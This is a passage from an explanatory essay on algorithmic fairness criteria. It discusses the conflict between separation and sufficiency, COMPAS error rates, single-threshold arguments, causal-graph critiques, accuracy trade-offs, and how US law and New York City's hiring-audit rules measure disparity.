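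If a system satisfies sufficiency exactly, the last term is zero, and the violation of separation is I(Ŷ; A) − I(A; Y), which is how much more information the prediction gives about the group than the label does. Separation and sufficiency can therefore both hold only if the prediction and the label are equally informative about the group.

For a binary label, this condition is very strict. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a member of group a with prediction ŷ has label 1 are

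p_a / (1 − p_a) × P(ŷ | Y = 1) / P(ŷ | Y = 0)

Separation makes the second fraction the same for all groups, and sufficiency requires the whole product to be the same for all groups. If base rates differ, both conditions can hold only when the second fraction is zero or infinite, meaning the prediction ŷ occurs with only one of the two labels. A system can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction determines the label.

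Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar theorem for risk scores that needs less than full separation. They assume calibration, so that of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group, 30 percent have label 1. A group's average score then equals its base rate. Suppose that people with label 1 average m₁ in every group and people with label 0 average m₀. Then

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Unless prediction is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0), only one value of p solves this equation, so all groups must have the same base rate. If a score only comes close to meeting all the conditions, it must still be close to perfect prediction, or the base rates must be nearly equal.

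There are other exceptions when there are more than two labels. One example from Benger and Ligett works like an exam with three questions, where pupils in one group answer each question correctly with probability 1/2 and pupils in the other with probability 1/4. The label records which questions a pupil got right, and the prediction is only the number of right answers. Separation holds because the label determines that number. Sufficiency also holds, because pupils with two right answers are equally likely to have missed any of the three questions, whatever their group. Yet the groups differ in their results, and the prediction doesn't determine the label.

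Chouldechova gives a formula for the binary case that shows how large the conflict is. With PPV for the share of positive predictions that are correct,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In ProPublica's data, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If a tool had equal PPV and equal true positive rates for the two groups, its false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio is 1.91. The higher true positive rate for Black defendants raises the ratio, and their slightly higher PPV lowers it. A tool with equal PPV would therefore have to violate separation in some way, but not in the particular way that ProPublica found.

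Developers can also compromise between separation and sufficiency instead of abandoning one of them. Benger and Ligett study the smallest violation of sufficiency achievable at each level of separation violation. If the system's input features contain everything that connects group and outcome, this minimum falls to zero along a convex curve as the permitted violation of separation grows. The convexity suggests that giving up a little sufficiency can improve separation by a relatively large amount.

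No system can satisfy sufficiency if the developer removes the sensitive attribute and the remaining features contain less information about the group than the label does. In one simulated population, the features contained 0.035 nats of information about the group and the label contained 0.044, so every possible system violated sufficiency by at least 0.009 nats. Violating separation raises that minimum, so in this case a developer can't justify the violation as necessary for sufficiency.

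### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to comparing error rates at all. They consider a court that weighs the benefit of preventing crime against the harm of detention. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the court should detain anyone whose risk of committing a crime is at least 50 percent. Applying this threshold to everyone treats equally risky people equally, but error rates can still differ between groups.

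Suppose a court has exact risk estimates for two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and detains everyone with a risk of at least 50 percent.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with 20% risk | 500 | 250 |
| Defendants with 40% risk | 0 | 500 |
| Defendants with 60% risk (detained) | 500 | 250 |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33.3% | 100/600 = 16.7% |
| True positive rate | 300/400 = 75.0% | 150/400 = 37.5% |

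The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the gaps. Group 1 has a higher rate of one kind of error and a lower rate of the other because its risks are more spread out. This is called the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates depend on people far from the threshold, whereas a double standard would affect people near it.

The court could satisfy separation by releasing half of group 1's high-risk defendants at random. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 16.7 percent and a true positive rate of 37.5 percent. But the court would be releasing 250 people in group 1 while detaining 250 people in group 0 who have the same risk. About 150 of those released would commit a crime.

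This is a good argument against forcing error rates to be equal, but a weaker one for ignoring the gap, because a risk estimate depends on what the court knows. Suppose the 500 people in group 0 with an estimated risk of 40 percent are actually 250 people with a risk of 20 percent and 250 with a risk of 60 percent, and the court can't tell them apart with its data. The estimate is right on average, so the scores are calibrated. With better data, group 0's risk estimates would match group 1's, and both gaps would disappear. The violation would then have shown that the court's data are less informative about group 0. Because of this, at a threshold of 30 percent, the court would jail the 250 people whose risk is only 20 percent.

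Corbett-Davies and Goel recognize that a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse loans to creditworthy members of a minority. They recommend making risk estimates as accurate as possible, using the sensitive attribute if necessary. In Broward County, for example, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven were arrested again, compared with more than 60 percent of the men with that score. A court that relied on the score alone would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to be arrested again.

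They also accept that a single threshold is wrong in some cases, for example if detention harms one group more than another.

### Does the wronged person have a complaint?

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) argues that equality of false positive rates has nothing to do with fairness in itself. In Long's main example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, four of them wrong, so a B is correct 80 percent of the time in both sections. But 10 percent of the papers that deserve an A get a B in section 1, compared with 40 percent in section 2.

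A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B might complain that they were four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long replies that the student can complain about the mistake but can't claim that the grading was unfair to section 2. The difference arises only because the sections contain different numbers of good papers.

However, this does not fully explain Long's figures. If the teacher read every paper in the same way and A papers were equally easy to recognize in both sections, the same share of them would get a B in each section. Separation would hold, and Bs would be more reliable in section 2. Long's figures are possible only if the A papers in section 2 look weaker than those in section 1 or the teacher takes the section into account, and the error rates are the same in both cases. In the first case, the student's paper would have received the same grade in either section, and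 Long is right. In the second, the complaint is justified.

Long also argues that equal false positive rates would require different thresholds for different groups. If a city gave money to people at high risk of a new arrest, equalizing the rates would mean setting a higher threshold for Black people, making it harder for them to get the money. Different thresholds make sense only if errors harm one group more than another. Long thinks this may be true of pretrial detention, which may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities.

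One threshold on a calibrated score doesn't always produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate, although Long also states that it does. If everyone in group 0 had a risk of 45 percent, its base rate would be higher than group 1's, but it would have no false positives at a threshold of 50 percent. An auditor therefore can't assume that base rates alone explain a gap in the expected direction.

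### The same violation can have different causes

*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In its lending example, race influences both hair colour and credit rating. Credit rating and the interest rate both influence whether people repay, but the interest rate is unrelated to race. A prediction based on hair colour seems unfair, because hair colour is only a stand-in for race. Credit rating is a more natural basis, and the interest rate seems innocuous. Yet a prediction based on any one of the three generally violates separation.

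A system can violate separation even if its only input is an interest rate assigned at random. Suppose a lender assigns high and low rates by coin toss. In group 1, 10 percent of borrowers default at the low rate and 30 percent at the high rate. In group 0, the figures are 30 and 50 percent. Of the borrowers who default, 75 percent in group 1 and 62.5 percent in group 0 have the high rate. A system that predicts default for every high-rate loan therefore has a true positive rate 12.5 percentage points higher in group 1.

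Separation works better when the outcome causes the features, as in an example about advertising programming jobs. Programmers of either sex are equally likely to visit a website for programmers, so a prediction based on those visits satisfies separation, while one based on visits to a site that is more popular with women violates it.

Baer and colleagues consider such cases rare, because most systems predict the future from the past, and they call separation "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion". That seems too general, since a disease causes its symptoms and a person's identity determines what a camera records. A violation in diagnosis or face recognition therefore needs an explanation, such as symptoms that differ between groups or a model trained mostly on one group. In predictions of crime or loan default, even a harmless feature can produce a violation.

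Several causal graphs can fit the same joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, so no test on these three variables can show which graph is right. Baer and colleagues point out that Hardt and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they introduced equalized odds, and suggest instead comparing people who have the same expected outcome given their features. In practice, nobody knows that expected outcome exactly, and any estimate depends on which features the developer collected.

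A case from graduate admissions shows how conditioning on a variable can mislead. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.2 percent of male and 34.6 percent of female applicants to its graduate school. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and within departments the rates did not differ significantly. Many people took this as evidence against discrimination, but William Kruskal objected that comparing applicants within departments can mislead if something unrecorded influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows for such a hidden cause. The department is not a true label, but an auditor who compares people within strata of Y faces a similar problem.

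### What separation costs

Requiring separation can also make predictions less accurate. Suppose a medical test is positive for 90 percent of sick people and 20 percent of healthy people in each of two equally large groups. Half of group 1 and a tenth of group 0 are sick. A clinic that treats everyone with a positive test satisfies separation and makes the right decision for 83 percent of people.

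The clinic can raise this figure by using group membership. In group 0, a patient who tests positive has only a 33 percent chance of being sick, so the clinic makes fewer mistakes if it treats nobody in that group. Accuracy rises to 87.5 percent, and the information the decisions carry about the disease rises from 0.229 to 0.239 nats. But the true positive rate in group 0 falls from 90 percent to zero.

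Xu proves a general version of this result, with utility measured as I(Ŷ; Y). The theorem assumes that the features, here the test result, are independent of the group given the true label, and that every label occurs in every group. Under these conditions, any system with higher utility than the best system that ignores the sensitive attribute must violate separation.

The first assumption rarely holds in practice. When it fails, the theorem doesn't apply, and a system that ignores the sensitive attribute may violate separation through its other features. Xu's results on the Adult census data still fit the pattern. A model without access to sex almost satisfied separation, while a model with access to it had higher utility but clearly violated separation.

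The clinic example also counts against relying on a single threshold. A clinic that treats only people with at least a 50 percent chance of being sick applies the same standard to everyone and uses accurate risks, but it leaves every sick person in group 0 untreated. A defender of the single threshold could answer that 50 percent is too high, because missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy person. At any threshold between 11 and 33 percent, the clinic would again treat everyone with a positive test and satisfy separation. In this example, the violation was a sign that the clinic had weighed the two kinds of mistake badly.

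The amount of utility a developer must give up depends on the data. Xu shows, as do Benger and Ligett, that the highest achievable utility is a concave function of the permitted violation, provided the developer may choose at random between systems and reveal which one made each prediction. Each further equal reduction in the permitted violation then lowers the highest achievable utility by at least as much as the one before.

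In Xu's experiments on a bank's marketing data, utility fell steeply as the violation approached zero, but a model with a very small violation kept nearly all of its utility. On the Adult and COMPAS data, utility fell only gradually. The loss of utility under exact separation is therefore a weak justification for a large violation. A developer who defends a violation on grounds of accuracy should show how much accuracy the model would lose by meeting a reasonable tolerance.

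### What the law compares

US law does not generally require equal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the Constitution bars government agencies from acting with a discriminatory purpose, and that courts closely examine any decision that explicitly uses race. An agency that set a different threshold for each race to equalize error rates would invite such a review.

In employment and housing, the law also prohibits practices that have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been legal. Unequal error rates could serve as evidence in such a case,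 but the employer could still try to justify the practice that caused them.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, uses selection rates instead. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Neither calculation needs a true label, which employers rarely have for the applicants they reject. A tool can therefore select every group at the same rate while rejecting qualified applicants far more often in one group than in another.
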